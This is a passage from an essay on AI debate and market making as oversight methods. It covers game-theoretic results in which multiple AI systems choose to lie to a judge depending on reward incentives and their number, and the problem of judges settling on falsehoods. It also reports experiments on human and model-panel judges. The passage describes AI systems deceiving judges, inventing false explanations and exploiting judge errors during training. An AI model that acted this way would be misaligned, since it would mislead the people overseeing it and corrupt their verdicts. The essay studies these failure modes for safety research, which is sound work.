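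The systems choose their answers one after another, and each sees the earlier choices. If they all agree, the judge must accept their answer. Otherwise, each presents one piece of evidence per round for its answer, and the judge then picks the answer with the highest score. The judge selects one system at random from those that gave the chosen answer, and that system earns 1. Each system also earns a small amount ε if the judge is right. A negative ε gives the systems a slight incentive to lead the judge to a wrong answer.

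Suppose there are two possible answers, λ is slightly positive, and ε is slightly negative. Two systems that disagree present equal amounts of evidence, so the true answer wins after enough rounds. A judge who began with 90 percent confidence in the false answer would need 22 rounds if λ were 0.1. If the first system lies, the second does better by telling the truth and winning alone than by repeating the lie and sharing the reward. The first system predicts this and tells the truth, and the second then has to do the same.

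With three systems, the majority presents twice as much evidence as the minority and wins whether or not it is right. If the first two disagree, the third sides with the liar, because its chance of selection is one half either way and it prefers the judge to be wrong. The second system therefore lies even if the first told the truth, because lying raises its chance of selection from a third to a half. If the first lied, the second also lies to avoid being in the minority. The first system therefore lies too, because telling the truth would leave it in the minority.

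Sornwanee's first theorem extends this to any number of systems if λ and ε are small enough. The systems all tell the truth if their number is even and all lie if it is odd. A second theorem reverses both results when λ is negative and ε is positive. With an even number, the two sides can tie and λ determines which answer wins, whereas an odd number always produces a majority, so the systems' slight preference about the judge determines it instead.

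Real judges do not fit this model well. Selection neglect is a reasonable simplification for some judges, since people often fail to allow for a speaker's motives. But Sornwanee's judge also treats each piece of evidence as new and independent, even when several systems make the same point. No system can lower an answer's score by refuting the evidence for it, so the model leaves out the rebuttal that debate was supposed to depend on. It also assumes that every system reasons perfectly about what later systems will do.

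The theorems are better understood as a warning about judges who count arguments instead of weighing them. They also show how much the two-system case depends on λ being positive, which is close to the original assumption that truth has an advantage over lies. If λ is negative, both systems lie. λ could well be negative for the vault, where the fake video is easy to show and the tampering is hard to explain.

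### When the judge settles on a falsehood

The main objection to all these methods is that a verdict can be stable without being true. Hubinger accepts this, and thinks some false arguments may convince a person more than any true one, even after the person has heard every counterargument. He tentatively expects market making to do somewhat better than debate, because the trader can argue for any position, not only the two that the debaters chose. A commenter pointed out that an argument could also make the verdict stable by persuading the judge not to read any others.

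Some questions may take longer to settle than any training procedure allows. Another commenter gave the example of someone asking in 1690 whether liberal democracy was a good idea, which people have debated for centuries and still disagree about. If the process stopped after a fixed number of rounds, the verdict would mostly reflect what the judge already believed. Hubinger would stop only when the predictions had converged, but he could not say what a trained market maker would do with a question that takes longer to converge than any it was trained on.

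To make lies easier to expose, Hubinger suggests attaching to each argument a copy of the trader as it was when it wrote the argument. A later trader can question the copy or inspect its internal computation, and earns a reward if it convinces the judge that the argument was a lie. This would help against a trader that invents a sensor failure, but it would not help the owner who cannot read the memory log, because everything he hears could be true. It also would not stop the market maker from deceiving people. Hubinger hopes to prevent that with separate checks on the market maker's computation.

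Another reply is that the judge needs to understand only small steps, as in the debate about the 1,024 numbers. This is convincing for arithmetic, where everyone agrees which sums are simpler. It is less clear how to break the claim that a particular pattern of memory access corrupts a camera into steps the owner could check, and the owner might need years of study to understand some of them.

Developers could also choose better judges or trust them selectively. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, judgments that people made with at least 85 percent confidence after a debate were right 75.0 percent of the time, compared with 61.3 percent for all judgments, but only 27.6 percent of judgments were that confident. Panels of language models did better when they were diverse. In seven-member panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one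 (16.5 against 8.6 percent). In panels of different models, they gave up wrong answers more often (27.8 against 11.1 percent). Even a diverse panel would agree on a falsehood if none of its members could follow the argument against it.

A more modest reply is that training may not need every verdict to be true, as long as the model gains more from solving problems than from exploiting the judge's mistakes. This was roughly the situation in Kenton and colleagues' debate training, where the judge kept making errors but the model's accuracy did not collapse. That judge, however, could in principle have checked each solution itself. If no argument can correct the judge's error, as with the owner who cannot read the log, training will still reward the answer he already believes, even when a critic argues for the honest one.
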